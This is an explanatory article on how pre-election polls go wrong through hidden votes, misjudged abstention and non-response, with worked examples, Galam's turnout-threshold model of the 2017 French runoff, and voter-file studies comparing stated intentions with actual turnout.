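# Hidden votes and misjudged abstention in pre-election polls: how they cause errors and how forecasters correct for them

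## What a pre-election poll has to predict

A pre-election poll questions a sample of people to estimate how the electorate will divide its votes, and forecasters average many such polls to judge who is ahead. Most opinion surveys describe a population that already exists, such as the adults of a country. A pre-election poll has to describe the people who will vote, and they become a group only on election day. In *Can Likely Voter Models Be Improved?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Keeter and Igielnik call this problem unique in survey research because pollsters must model "a population that does not yet exist".

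A pollster needs to know whether each respondent will vote and for whom, but can observe neither. The best evidence on both is usually what the respondent says, which can mislead. Many people who say they will vote stay at home, and some who say they won't vote turn up. A poll misjudges abstention when it counts people who will not vote or leaves out people who will. It misses a hidden vote when a respondent has a preference but does not reveal it.

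### From one interview to a published figure

Pollsters first have to reach people, and they do so in different ways. In April, polling firms working for Fox News (2026) randomly selected telephone numbers from a national voter file, a database of registered voters that draws on the states' public lists. They interviewed 1,001 people: 635 on mobile phones, 116 on landlines and 250 online, through a link in a text message. Pew Research Center (2026) instead repeatedly surveys a standing panel of about 10,000 adults. In a survey that January, 92% of the panel members it invited answered, but the cumulative response rate, which also counts everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out, was 3%. Cheaper polls recruit volunteers through advertisements and reward websites. Dimock (2026) warns in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that pollsters who use these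 sources also have to weed out fake respondents, some of them AI bots.

Suppose a thirty-year-old woman without a college degree answers the poll. She says she will probably vote but has not decided whom to vote for. She and her numbers are invented.

The pollster next weights the sample, counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches known facts about the population. College graduates answer surveys more readily than other people, according to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024), so a raw sample tends to include too many of them. The pollster therefore counts our respondent as 1.5 people and a retired graduate as 0.7. Real polls weight on many traits at once. The data journalist G. Elliott Morris adjusted a sample of 1,566 adults to census figures on age, race, sex, income, education, region and metropolitan status,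 and then to benchmarks for party identification and the 2024 presidential vote (Morris (2026), in *Strength In Numbers/Verasight Monthly U.S. Politics Poll, February 2026 Wave*). Weighting on political traits has become normal in the United States. According to Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted on party or past vote. For past vote, pollsters often have only the recalled vote, which is the respondent's own answer when asked whom they chose last time.

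The pollster must also decide how to treat a respondent who says she is undecided. An interviewer can press her on which way she leans. If she still gives no answer, the pollster can report her as undecided, assign her to a party based on her other answers, or drop her and recalculate the percentages without her. Dropping her implicitly assumes that undecided people will split between the parties exactly as decided people do.

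A Spanish poll shows how much the treatment of undecided voters can matter. The CIS, Spain's state polling institute, interviewed 8,034 people between 10 and 17 November 2026, before the general election of 29 November, and 13.8% had not decided on a party. Elia (2026), in *El 13,8% de los españoles no sabe a quién votar el 29-N*, reports that the undecided made up 11.7% of those who recalled voting for the Socialists (PSOE) in 2023, 7.3% of those who recalled voting for the conservative PP and 4.1% of those who recalled voting for the radical-right Vox. An estimate that excludes the undecided therefore counts at most 88 of every 100 former PSOE voters, but up to 96 of every 100 former Vox voters. That estimate understates PSOE's support if most of the undecided return to their old party, but may be about right if they abstain. Elia notes that some will return to their usual party, others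 will switch, and some will abstain.

The turnout model, or likely-voter model, is the rule a pollster uses to decide whether and how much each respondent counts in the forecast, based on how likely they are to vote. Under a cut-off method, the pollster keeps everyone above a chosen likelihood and drops the rest, so our respondent counts as either 1.5 people or none. Under a probabilistic method, the pollster keeps everyone and multiplies each person's weight by their estimated chance of voting. If hers is 60%, she counts as 0.9 people, while the retired graduate, at 95%, counts as about 0.67. With the same answers, she counts for more than he does under the probabilistic method but is dropped under a cut-off set above 60%.

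Each candidate's headline number is the sum of these fractions for that candidate, divided by the total. It normally appears with a margin of sampling error, about 3 points either way for a sample of 1,000. That margin covers only chance variation in who is sampled, not errors from a wrong turnout model or false answers. Pew Research Center estimates that the average total error is closer to twice what the printed margin implies.

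### Adults, registered voters and likely voters

Pollsters report results for three populations, each smaller than the last. Mystery Pollster's *The Why & How of Likely Voters*, a 2004 post by the pollster Mark Blumenthal, gives their sizes for the 2000 presidential election. The United States had 203 million people of voting age, of whom about 130 million were registered. Of these, 105 million voted for a presidential candidate, or 52% of adults and 80% of registered voters. When CBS and *The New York Times* polled registered voters in 2004, 97% said they were likely to vote in the coming election, so a pollster who believed them would have excluded almost no one.

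Pollsters can use one set of interviews to study more than one population. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew survey from the summer of 2026 that included 3,554 adults, of whom 2,779 were registered voters. Gallup has long taken people's word that they are registered, whereas a sample from a voter file starts with people whom the state lists. "Likely voter" has no official definition, so who counts as one depends on the pollster's turnout model.

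Non-voters in a sample bias a poll only if they would have voted differently from the voters, as Trussler explains in *Election Polling*. Often they would have. During the 2024 campaign, one Pennsylvania poll had Kamala Harris 4 points ahead among registered voters and Donald Trump 1 point ahead among likely voters. The poll counted people as likely voters only if they were certain to vote and very interested in the election, according to a reader's angry letter quoted in Franklin & Marshall College Poll's *Thinking About Likely Voters*. This filter moved the margin 5 points with no change in anyone's opinion. When a pollster switches from registered to likely voters during a campaign, the result can look like a change in opinion. Good Authority, a political science site, attributes to such a switch a shift in a Pew series from a 5-point Democratic lead to a 3-point Republican one within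 two weeks.

The adjustment also does not always favour the same side. Keeter and Igielnik, writing about the 2014 House elections, describe Republican supporters as the more reliable voters, especially in years without a presidential race. In 2026 Democrats had the advantage. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, weighted a sample of all adults to match Trump's 1.5-point win in 2024. Those who said they would definitely vote in the midterms had favoured Harris over Trump by 5.2 points.

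### The hidden vote

A respondent can hide a vote in several ways. The most visible is refusal, where the person answers the other questions but declines the one about the vote. A false "undecided" is harder to spot because it is mixed in with the honest ones. The CIS's 13.8% undecided, for example, does not separate people who were torn between parties from people who preferred not to tell a stranger. A false choice, where the respondent names a party they do not intend to support, causes the largest error per respondent because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. A respondent can also falsely claim that they won't vote, which is a polite way to end an awkward line of questions.

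This last form combines hidden votes and misjudged abstention. Suppose the woman of thirty has a favourite she would rather not name, so she tells the interviewer that she is staying at home. The pollster now treats her as a predicted abstainer, a respondent who will not vote, and cuts her weight from 0.9 to roughly zero. If she then votes, the miss looks like a turnout error because her candidate's supporters voted in greater numbers than the model allowed, although the cause was concealment. A better turnout model would only partly help. A voter file might show that she votes at every election, but if she never named a candidate, the pollster still has no preference to count.

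Marist Poll, a university polling institute in New York State, notes that some people who say they are not going to vote decide to do so in the end, so a respondent who does this was not necessarily lying. The CIS recorded 3.8% who said they would not vote. Some of them will have meant it, some will have changed their minds and some may have been hiding a choice, but they all gave the same answer.

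A late change of mind can also look like a hidden vote, even though the respondent answered truthfully at the time. The political scientist Costas Panagopoulos, interviewed by Stevenson (2026) for *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, said that in general a gap between polls and results may come from late events as well as from a fault in the polls. Telling these causes apart usually requires interviewing the same people again after the election.

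The other is non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer polls differ politically from people who do not. Non-respondents are missing from the data entirely, while people who hide their vote are in it with a missing or false answer. Keeter (2026) reports in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* that Democratic supporters were more likely than Republican supporters to take pre-election surveys that year. Pollsters can partly correct for this by giving more weight to the Republicans who did answer. Weighting does little about respondents who name the wrong candidate, because their false answers are weighted too.

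Non-response can also cause errors in a turnout model directly. On Mystery Pollster, Blumenthal cites work by the political scientist John Brehm on surveys from the late 1980s, which found that reluctant respondents tended to be non-voters. If that holds more widely, a sample of adults contains too many voters from the start. Suppose a pollster correctly expects 55% of adults to vote and keeps only the 55% of the sample most likely to vote. If 65% of the sample will vote, the pollster discards some people who will vote. Blumenthal acknowledged in 2004 that there was little hard evidence either way.

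### How far off was the poll?

Suppose the final poll in a two-candidate race has the Democrat ahead by 51% to 49%, and the Democrat wins by 53% to 47%. The poll understated the Democrat's share by 2 points. The error on the margin, meaning the forecast lead minus the actual lead, is 2 minus 6, or minus 4 points. It is twice as large because every point missing from one candidate's share was added to the other's. News reports often switch between the two measures without saying so, but a "4-point miss" on the margin and a "2-point miss" on a share describe the same error here.

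The sign of an error shows which side the poll favoured, and the minus sign here means that it underestimated the Democrat. An absolute error keeps only the size. Averaged over many races, absolute errors show how far off a pollster typically was, while signed errors show whether it leaned towards one side. The two averages can give very different impressions of the same polls. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared final polls with results in six close Senate races of November 2026, all of which Democrats won. In the table, a plus sign means that the poll overstated the Democrat's lead.

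| Senate race | Democrat's winning margin | AtlasIntel's error on the margin | YouGov's error on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 4.3 | +1.2 | not included |
| Iowa | 4.2 | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Kansas | 5.4 | +1.6 | −4.4 |
| Maine | 6.2 | +2.9 | −1.2 |
| Ohio | 5.0 | +2.5 | −3.0 |
| Texas | 12.1 | −6.2 | −8.1 |
| Average signed error | | +0.3 | −4.0 |
| Average absolute error | | 2.4 | 4.0 |

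AtlasIntel's signed average error is close to zero only because a 6-point miss in Texas cancelled several smaller misses in the other direction. YouGov's signed and absolute averages are the same size because all five of its errors ran in one direction. Chance alone seldom produces that pattern, but a shared cause such as a wrong turnout model or a one-sided hidden vote does, so the signed error matters most for judging either.

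Authors also disagree on whether to subtract the poll from the result or the result from the poll. Pew subtracted the polling average from the actual Democratic margin in its first review of 2026, as summarised in *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026), so a positive figure means the polls were too low for the Democrats. On that measure, Democrats beat their polls by at least 2 points in 23 of 27 races for senator or governor, and by about 4 points on average.

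### Why countries differ

In the United States, each state keeps a public record of who voted, though not for whom. Researchers can match survey respondents to these records to obtain a validated vote, meaning turnout confirmed by official records rather than self-report. Spain publishes how many people voted but not a list of who did, so pollsters there cannot check whether a respondent who promised to vote actually voted. In Australia, where voting is compulsory, about nine in ten enrolled voters take part. Pollsters there have far less abstention to misjudge, but respondents can conceal their choice of party as easily as anywhere else.

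## How misjudged abstention and hidden votes move a forecast

A forecast can still be right even if the pollster excludes the people predicted to abstain and a quarter of them then vote. The error depends on how many of them vote and how far their preferences differ from everyone else's.

### Predicted abstainers who vote

Take a race between two candidates, A and B, and a pollster who uses a cut-off method. Let w be the fraction of the actual electorate that the pollster had written off as abstainers. Let a₁ be A's support among predicted voters and a₀ A's support among predicted abstainers. Assume for now that, within each group, A's and B's supporters are equally likely to vote. A's true share of the vote is then

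(1 − w)a₁ + w·a₀

The pollster has dropped the second group and reports a₁. Forecast minus result is therefore

a₁ − (1 − w)a₁ − w·a₀ = w(a₁ − a₀)

The error on the margin is twice this error on A's share. If the predicted abstainers support A at the same rate as the predicted voters, the error is zero, however many of those abstainers vote. Under this assumption, predicted voters who stay home add no error of their own. They only shrink the electorate, which raises w.

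In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 people, the pollster classes 600 as voters and 400 as abstainers. On election day, 85% of the predicted voters (510 people) and 25% of the predicted abstainers (100 people) vote, so the electorate is 610 and w is 100/610, or 16.4%. A has 50% support among the predicted voters and 60% among the predicted abstainers. The poll shows a tie, but A wins 315 of the 610 votes and beats B by 3.3 points.

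At the next election the pollster uses the same method, and the predicted voters behave exactly as before. This time 40% of the predicted abstainers vote, and only 45% of them support A.

| | First election | Next election |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted voters who vote | 510 of 600 | 510 of 600 |
| Predicted abstainers who vote | 100 of 400 | 160 of 400 |
| w | 16.4% | 23.9% |
| A's support among predicted voters | 50% | 50% |
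| A's support among predicted abstainers | 60% | 45% |
| Forecast lead for A | 0 | 0 |
| Actual lead for A | +3.3 | −2.4 |
| Error on the margin | −3.3 | +2.4 |

A forecaster who corrects for the polling error in the first election will add 3.3 points to A's lead in the second. A then loses by 2.4 points, so the forecast misses by 5.7 points, compared with 2.4 without the correction. Past polling errors mislead forecasters in this way when the voters who caused them have since changed their behaviour or their minds.

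The sign of the error flipped because the predicted abstainers' preferences moved from one side of the predicted voters' preferences to the other, not because more of them voted. Had they still favoured A by 60% to 40%, the higher turnout would only have increased the old error from 3.3 points to 4.8. Pollsters can see this shift before election day if they ask everyone which candidate they prefer, including people who seem unlikely to vote.

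Using those answers helps even when the turnout estimate is out of date. Suppose the pollster in the second election keeps the predicted abstainers and weights each at 25%, the turnout rate from the previous election, when the true rate is 40%. The forecast then puts A 1.6 points behind, an error of only 0.7 points.

In Pew's first review of 2026, Democrats beat their polls by about 4 points. By the formula, with w at 16.4%, dropped abstainers alone would cause a miss of that size only if they were about 12 points more Democratic than the predicted voters, say 62% against 50%. That gap is large but not impossible, and both w and the actual gap have to be measured from voting records.

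### Voters who conceal their choice

Now suppose the pollster predicts turnout perfectly, but some voters hide their choice. A and B are tied, with 500 supporters each in a sample of 1,000 voters. Ten per cent of A's supporters and 5% of B's falsely say they are undecided. The pollster hears 450 people name A and 475 name B, drops the other 75, and recalculates the shares. B now leads by 51.35% to 48.65%, a false lead of 2.7 points.

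The error depends on the difference between the rates at which the two candidates' supporters conceal their choice. In a tied race, if 10% conceal on both sides, the poll still shows a tie, even though a tenth of the sample hasn't revealed a choice. If 5% of A's supporters conceal and none of B's do, only 2.5% of the sample looks undecided, yet the poll gives B a false lead of 2.6 points. A small undecided share is therefore little evidence that a poll is accurate.

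False choices cause an even larger error. If the same 50 and 25 people claimed to support the opponent, the poll would count 475 for A and 525 for B, giving B a false lead of 5 points. It would also report no undecided voters, so forecasters would see no sign of a problem in the figures.

The formula for predicted abstainers also applies to voters who falsely say they are undecided, because the pollster drops them too. These 75 respondents are 7.5% of the electorate, and two-thirds of them support A, compared with 48.65% of those who stated a choice. Multiplying 7.5% by this 18-point gap gives an error of 1.35 points on A's share, or 2.7 points on the margin.

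### The same miss from different causes

After the election, the forecaster knows that the poll had B ahead by 2.7 points and that the result was a tie. This error would occur if 10% of A's voters and 5% of B's concealed their choice. It would also occur if everyone answered honestly but the turnout model had wrongly predicted that 16.4% of those who voted would abstain, and 57% of that group backed A.

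If A's supporters concealed their votes, the forecaster should give A two-thirds of the undecided. If the poll misjudged turnout, the forecaster should add the predicted abstainers back in. Either correction, tuned to this election, would have produced the right number, so the miss alone cannot show which one to use. At the next election, the two corrections can give different results. If A's supporters no longer feel embarrassed, the correction for concealment will create an error of about 2.7 points in A's favour. If a closer race brings out more of the predicted abstainers, the correction for turnout will have to be larger.

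Non-response bias is another possible cause of error, and even its direction can be uncertain. *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (2025) gives the example of a survey that finds 40% approval for a politician. The true figure could be 60% if approvers are less inclined to answer, or 20% if they are more inclined. Plausible differences in response rates could produce either error. Disapprovers would have to answer 2.25 times as readily as approvers in the first case, and approvers about 2.7 times as readily as disapprovers in the second.

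Writers on polling sometimes combine these causes. Makse (2021), in *Why polls fail to predict elections*, uses "the hidden vote" for any group that polls under-represent, and argues that re-weighting fails when such a group decides to vote on election day. Makse's example is Argentina in 2019, where traditional polls badly underestimated Cristina Fernández. This usage covers both non-response and misjudged abstention, and it doesn't require anyone to have concealed anything from an interviewer. The distinction matters because a better question might get people to reveal a vote they would otherwise conceal, but it cannot reach people who never answered the phone.

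### Galam's model of differentiated abstention

The formula w(a₁ − a₀) assumes that, within each group, both candidates' supporters vote at the same rate. If 87% of A's predicted voters and 83% of B's turn out in the first election, overall turnout in the group is still 85%, but A wins by 5.2 points instead of 3.3, even though the pollster has classified everyone the same way.

Serge Galam, a physicist at the French research centre CNRS who applies physics methods to politics, built a model around this kind of difference. In Galam (2017), *Marine Le Pen can breach her glass ceiling*, the polls are right about what everyone prefers and the only uncertainty is who acts on it. Let I be A's support in the polls, x the turnout rate of A's supporters and y that of B's. A collects xI votes and B collects y(1 − I), so A wins when

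xI > y(1 − I), which rearranges to I > y/(x + y)

If both candidates' supporters turn out at the same rate, A needs more than half of the support to win. If 90% of A's supporters vote and 65% of B's do, that threshold falls to 0.65/1.55, or 41.9%, so A wins with 42% support.

Galam had a particular election in mind, the French presidential runoff of 7 May 2017, in which Marine Le Pen of the far-right National Front was certain to trail whoever faced her. Many voters rejected her, but a good number of them also disliked her opponent. Galam expected some to tell pollsters they would vote against her and then to stay at home, or to cast a blank or spoiled ballot, because voting for the other candidate was too distasteful. He called this unavowed abstention and presented it as the counterpart of the "ashamed" vote that had once led polls to underestimate the National Front. The scenarios that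 he published combined turnout rates he thought plausible:

| Le Pen supporters' turnout | Opponent's supporters' turnout | Support Le Pen needs | Support assumed | Le Pen's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 41.9% | 42% | 50.1% |
| 90% | 70% | 43.8% | 44% | 50.3% |
| 85% | 69.5% | 45.0% | 45% | 50.0% (just over half) |
| 85% | 69.5% | 45.0% | 43% | 48.0% |

A small change in support greatly changes the turnout a candidate needs to win. Shortly before the vote, Galam calculated in the *New York Times* article *Abstention, France's Last Temptation* that if Le Pen's support rose from 39% to 42%, the turnout her opponent, Emmanuel Macron, needed among his supporters would rise by 8 points to 69%. He added that this was a possibility, not a prediction.

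Macron won the runoff with 66.1% of the vote to Le Pen's 33.9%, on a turnout of 74.6% of registered voters (Robert Schuman Foundation, 2017). The Conversation's *Macron crushes Le Pen 66-34 in French presidential runoff* puts the final polls at about 62 to 38, a lead of 24 points, when the actual lead was 32. The polls had therefore underestimated Macron's lead by about 8 points, the opposite of the error Galam had warned about.

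Part of Galam's mechanism did occur. Ifop's *Le profil des électeurs et les clefs du second tour* (2017), a survey of 2,470 registered voters on the day of the runoff, estimated turnout by first-round choice. Only 64% of those who had backed the left-wing candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon voted, and 76% of those who had backed the conservative François Fillon. Le Pen's first-round voters turned out at 89%, much as Galam had supposed. But Macron's turned out at 95%, and they had given him 8.7 million of the 20.8 million votes he won in the runoff. For average turnout among Macron's supporters to fall to 65%, those who had backed other candidates in the first round would have had to abstain at far higher rates than they did.

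Many reluctant voters also admitted their reluctance to pollsters. In the last Ipsos (2017) poll before the vote, 35% of Mélenchon's voters named neither finalist. Afterwards, Ipsos' *Sociologie des électorats et profil des abstentionnistes* (2017) estimated that 24% of them had abstained and 17% had cast a blank or spoiled ballot. Most of the people Galam expected to mislead the pollsters had apparently told them the truth, so the polls had never counted them as Macron voters.

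Galam's *Unavowed Abstention Can Overturn Poll Predictions* (2018) argues that unavowed abstention did occur in the 2017 French presidential runoff but hurt Le Pen. It assumes that true support on election day was 38 to 62, as in the polls. Le Pen won 30.0% of all ballots cast, including blank and spoiled ones, and 30.0 divided by 38 is 0.79, so 21% of her supporters must not have voted for her. The same calculation gives 6% for Macron. Galam attributes the difference to the televised debate a few days earlier, in which Le Pen performed badly and lost many people who had been about to vote for her for the first time.

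This inference is weak. The calculation starts from ballots cast, so it leaves out everyone who stayed at home and counts only the 11.5% of ballots that were blank or spoiled as "abstention". It assigns about 70% of those to Le Pen's supporters. That is hard to believe, because Ipsos estimates that 17% of Mélenchon's voters and 15% of Fillon's cast such ballots, and both groups preferred Macron to Le Pen by a wide margin.

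In that last Ipsos poll, 16% of the people certain to vote named no candidate, and the published 63 to 37 split left them out. With them included, Macron has 53% of the group and Le Pen 31%. If the undeclared cast all the blank and spoiled ballots and the rest of them, about 4.5% of the group, voted for Macron, the result would be 65 to 35. That would account for over half of the gap between the poll and the 66.1 to 33.9 outcome. This is the extreme case, because some of the undeclared must have chosen Le Pen. The poll does not show whether those who chose Macron were hiding a preference or had yet to form one.

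Opinion was also moving towards Macron. An Ipsos (2017) poll put him at 61.5% on 4 May, up 2.5 points in a few days, and the next put him at 63%. Galam himself cites a survey of 1,157 debate viewers in which Macron gained a net 3.5 points and Le Pen lost 3.1, partly because some viewers changed sides. The French polling miss of 2017 has at least three possible explanations, and Galam's fits the evidence least well. In the 2022 rematch the polls again overestimated Le Pen. According to the Korbel School's *Macron Wins, But by Bigger Margin Than Expected*, Macron led by 10 points on the final Friday, after which French pollsters may not publish new results, and won by 16 on the Sunday despite unusually high abstention.

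None of this refutes the threshold, which is only arithmetic. (Galam's forecast of a Trump victory in 2020, which Galam (2020) acknowledges as a failure, came from a separate model of how opinions spread.) But x and y are unknown before the election and, as Galam points out, remain unknown after it, since the official count gives only the total turnout and the split of the votes. The threshold is most useful for working out how lopsided turnout would have to be to change the result. In a tied race with turnout around 75%, a 5-point turnout gap between the two sides shifts the margin by 3.3 points. With turnout around 50%, as in many midterms, the same gap shifts it by 5 points.

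### How wrong could a poll be?

When the cause of an error is hard to identify, a pollster might still state how large the error could be. The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski propose a way to do this in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024). They start from the mean square error, which is the variance of an estimate (how much it varies from sample to sample) plus the square of its bias (how far off it is on average). The usual margin of error reflects only the variance. Their total margin of error is the square root of the largest mean square error consistent with what the pollster is willing to assume.

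For a *New York Times*/Siena College poll in the summer of 2024, interviewers called more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 responded, about 1.4%. Among respondents who chose between the two main candidates, Donald Trump had 54.4% and Joe Biden 45.6%, with a conventional margin of error of plus or minus 2.5 points. If the pollster assumes nothing about the 98.6% who did not respond, all of them might support Trump or none might, so his support could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99.4%. The midpoint, 50.1%, minimizes the largest possible error, which is still 49.3 points in either direction.

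No pollster could publish that, and Dominitz and Manski do not expect the assumptions to stay so bare. They show what each extra assumption buys:

| Assumption about people who did not respond | Estimate for Trump | Total margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | ±49.3 |
| Between 30% and 70% of them support Trump | 50.1% | ±19.7 |
| Their support for Trump is 0 to 10 points lower than respondents' | 49.5% | ±5.1 |

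The last row assumes that supporters of the trailing candidate, Biden at the time, are less likely to answer. Besides changing the width of the interval, this lowers Trump's estimated share by nearly 5 points and removes his lead, even though the poll's answers are the same. This is both a strength and a weakness of the method, because the result now depends on a judgement about people who were not interviewed. The conventional 54.4% also depends on a judgement, that non-respondents resemble respondents, but the published margin of error does not reflect it.

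A bigger sample helps little because it reduces the variance but not the worst-case bias. With a 1.4% response rate and no assumptions, the total margin would be 49.3 points even for a poll of unlimited size. Weighting helps only if the pollster assumes that, within each age or education group, the people who answered vote like those who did not. The total margin leaves out the factor of 1.96 that pollsters use to get the familiar 95% margin of error. Without that factor, the sampling error in this poll would be 1.3 points.

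Real polls do far better than the worst case. Morris's *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compared 10,443 American polls from 1998 to 2025 with the results and found that 23% missed by more than the sampling margin, rather than the expected 5%. That fits Pew's estimate that the real error is about twice the stated one. But such an estimate describes past polls and doesn't limit how badly another kind of poll could do. *Survey statistics total margin of error II* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, makes this point about an earlier finding of the same factor of two. That finding came from polls that were neither true probability samples nor worst cases, and the factor can be huge in non-random samples.

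Dominitz and Manski say that pollsters could treat turnout in the same way, by setting credible limits on how many respondents will not vote and how many of those classed as unlikely voters will. They leave the calculation to others, but the invented sample of 1,000 can illustrate it. Suppose the pollster assumes only that between 80% and 90% of the predicted voters will vote, and between 20% and 45% of the predicted abstainers. Then w lies between 12.9% and 27.3%. In the first election, where the predicted abstainers favour A by 60% to 40%, A's true lead is between 2.6 and 5.5 points. In the next, where only 45% of them support A, A trails by between 1.3 and 2.7 points.

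Both ranges contain the actual result and predict the right winner, without using information about the last poll's errors. The ranges are valid only if the predicted abstainers answer honestly and those of them who end up voting have the same preferences as those who don't. A pollster who doubts either condition has to widen the ranges, and in a race this close, a little widening would make the winner uncertain.

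## What people say about voting and what they do

The invented samples above assumed that 25% or 40% of the people a pollster classifies as abstainers go on to vote. American researchers can measure the real rate from the states' voting records. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, compared 29,403 interviews from seven pre-election surveys with these records. They used "flake-out" for people who said they would vote but did not, and "flake-in" for people who said they would not vote but did.

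### Seven surveys checked against voter files

Five of the surveys took place before the 2008 presidential election. Interviewers phoned landlines, using a list of registered voters for four surveys and randomly generated numbers for the fifth. They asked whether the respondent was almost certain to vote, would probably vote, had a 50-50 chance or did not expect to vote. After the election, Rogers and Aida found the voting records of 11,025 respondents in 39 states.

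The other two surveys were less typical. In New Jersey in 2009, callers for a get-out-the-vote group phoned Black and Hispanic registered voters who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006. The callers said they were calling to encourage people to vote, then asked whether they planned to. In Wisconsin in 2011, callers for the AFL-CIO, a union federation, asked registered voters about the coming elections to recall state senators.

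| | Presidential election, 2008 | New Jersey, 2009 | Wisconsin recalls, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 11,025 | 13,265 | 5,100 |
| Voted, among all respondents | 84.1% | 41.5% | 75.1% |
| Gave the firmest "yes" | 9,272 | 8,798 | 4,021 |
| Flake-out (said yes, did not vote) | 13.3% | 54.2% | 17.3% |
| Said they would not vote | 201 | 3,149 | 473 |
| Flake-in (said no, voted) | 54.7% | 29.3% | 39.5% |

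The flake-in rate for 2008 is surprisingly high, but it comes from only 201 people. About 110 of them voted, making up roughly 1% of voters in the sample. In New Jersey, where nearly a quarter of respondents said they would not vote, those who flaked in cast 17% of the votes.

A pollster who kept only the "almost certain" respondents in 2008 would have lost far more votes from people who gave lukewarm answers. Of the 1,753 respondents who gave any weaker answer, about 1,235 voted, making up 13% of the sample's voters. This share is w in the earlier formula, the fraction of the electorate that a poll leaves out. It is also 13% in Wisconsin, and 27% in New Jersey if the pollster drops everyone who said no or didn't know. When w is 13%, the poll would miss the margin by 4 points if support for a candidate differed by 15 points between the dropped voters and the rest.

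The errors of 2008 also happened to cancel out in the total. Among respondents, 84.1% were almost certain they would vote and 84.1% voted, because the number who were almost certain but didn't vote was close to the number who weren't almost certain but did. A pollster comparing only the two totals would have thought the turnout forecast was perfect, although more than one in eight of the people counted as certain voters stayed home.

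### Past voting against promises

The voter file lists the earlier elections in which each person voted, so Rogers and Aida could compare each respondent's answer with their voting record. The table shows the percentage who voted, grouped by their answer and by whether they had voted in both or neither of two earlier elections.

| | 2008 | New Jersey | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes, had voted in both | 93.5% | 79.7% | 91.6% |
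| Said no, had voted in both | 75.7% | 66.4% | 81.8% |
| Said yes, had voted in neither | 64.8% | 39.8% | 56.3% |
| Said no, had voted in neither | 31.5% | 24.2% | 16.0% |

Regular voters who said they would stay at home turned out at a higher rate than habitual abstainers who promised to vote. Some of these groups are small (the 75.7% is based on 70 people), but the pattern held in all three elections.

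Rogers and Aida also built statistical models that predict turnout from age and gender plus stated intention, past voting or both. They judged each model by its pseudo-R², which measures how much better it predicts than a guess based on average turnout alone. For 2008 it was 4.0% with stated intention, 10.8% with past voting and 12.3% with both. In the same order, the figures were 3.5%, 5.5% and 6.9% in New Jersey, and 13.6%, 18.1% and 22.1% in Wisconsin. Past voting was the better predictor in every election, but adding stated intention improved the model each time. "Hardly predicts" is a harsh description of the Wisconsin answers, since 83% of those who said "definitely" voted, compared with 40% of those who said no.

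People's memory of having voted is a poorer guide than the official record. The Wisconsin callers asked respondents whether they had voted in a state Supreme Court election that April. Four-fifths answered correctly, but 21% of those who said they had voted had not. The answers explained 13.8% of the variation in turnout in the recall elections, about the same as stated intention (13.6%).

Rogers and Aida call self-predictions "misleadingly unbiased" in their paper's title because people who said they would vote barely differed from people who said they wouldn't in party registration, age or race, although actual voters and non-voters did differ. In the 2008 surveys, 58% of actual voters had registered with a party, compared with 42% of non-voters. Actual voters were also four years older on average and less likely to be Black (6.4% against 10.6%). They attribute the discrepancy to flake-out,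 which was more common among Black respondents (20.8%, against 12.9% of white respondents), younger people and those with no party registration.

The effect on a poll of the 2008 electorate would have been small, however. Black respondents made up 7.0% of self-predicted voters and 6.4% of actual voters. Even if the Democrat's lead were 100 points larger among Black voters than among everyone else, this difference in shares would move the margin by only 0.6 points. Because 84% of the sample voted, self-predicted and actual voters were mostly the same people. The bias could be much larger where more people say they will vote and then don't.

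### The same answers in a sample of all adults

The Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of about 60,000 American adults, includes people who are missing from lists of registered voters. In an article for the website UnHerd, the polling firm Focaldata compared the study's 2020 interviews with the voter file. Of those who said they were certain to vote or had already voted, 27% did not vote. Of those who said they would "probably" vote, 23% did, compared with 74% in the 2008 surveys. Of those who said they would not vote, 5% did.

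Much of this difference probably comes from who was in the sample. Rogers and Aida's respondents were nearly all registered, and their average age in the 2008 surveys was 57. In a sample of all adults, many of those who say they won't vote are not registered, and in most states they cannot register in the last week even if they change their minds. A pollster who applies the turnout rate for people who answer "probably" in one kind of sample to the other could be wrong by 50 points.

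The 2020 data also show that people who said they would definitely vote followed through at different rates depending on their age and education. About half of the under-35s voted, compared with 85% of the over-65s. A pollster who counts all of them as voters gives the young about 1.7 times their proper influence relative to the old. Among people who made the same promise, 63% of those who had not finished high school voted, compared with 80% of those with postgraduate degrees.

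For 2024, the study contains over 36,000 validated voters and more than 23,000 non-voters, according to Tufts University's *Trump built his support in 2024 by taking advantage of cracks*. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) compared its unweighted answers with each state's result to test whether knowing who voted would have fixed the polling error. The typical error on Trump's share was 13 points among all respondents, 11 among those who said they had voted or would at least probably vote, and 12 among validated voters. These errors are partly due to keeping people who named neither candidate in the totals, and a published poll would have weighted the sample. But identifying voters from official turnout records was no more accurate than taking people's word. Trump's share was still too low when every "not sure" was counted as a Trump vote, which is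 the most that people hiding behind that answer could explain, because the sample held too few Trump voters.

### When a missing record is a missing match

All these rates depend on finding the right person in the voter file. Rogers and Aida matched 54% of interviews from the 2008 survey that dialled random numbers, where they had only a phone number, gender and age to match on. They matched 93% from the surveys that began with a voter list.

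In June 2026 the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, released its check of whether respondents had voted in the 2024 presidential election. Staff compared names, addresses and birth dates with a commercial voter file, according to the user's guide (ANES 2026). After the election they also showed many respondents up to five records and asked which was theirs. Of the 5,276 people they tried to match, 3,754 had a record of voting, 850 had a record that showed no vote, and 672 had no matching record.

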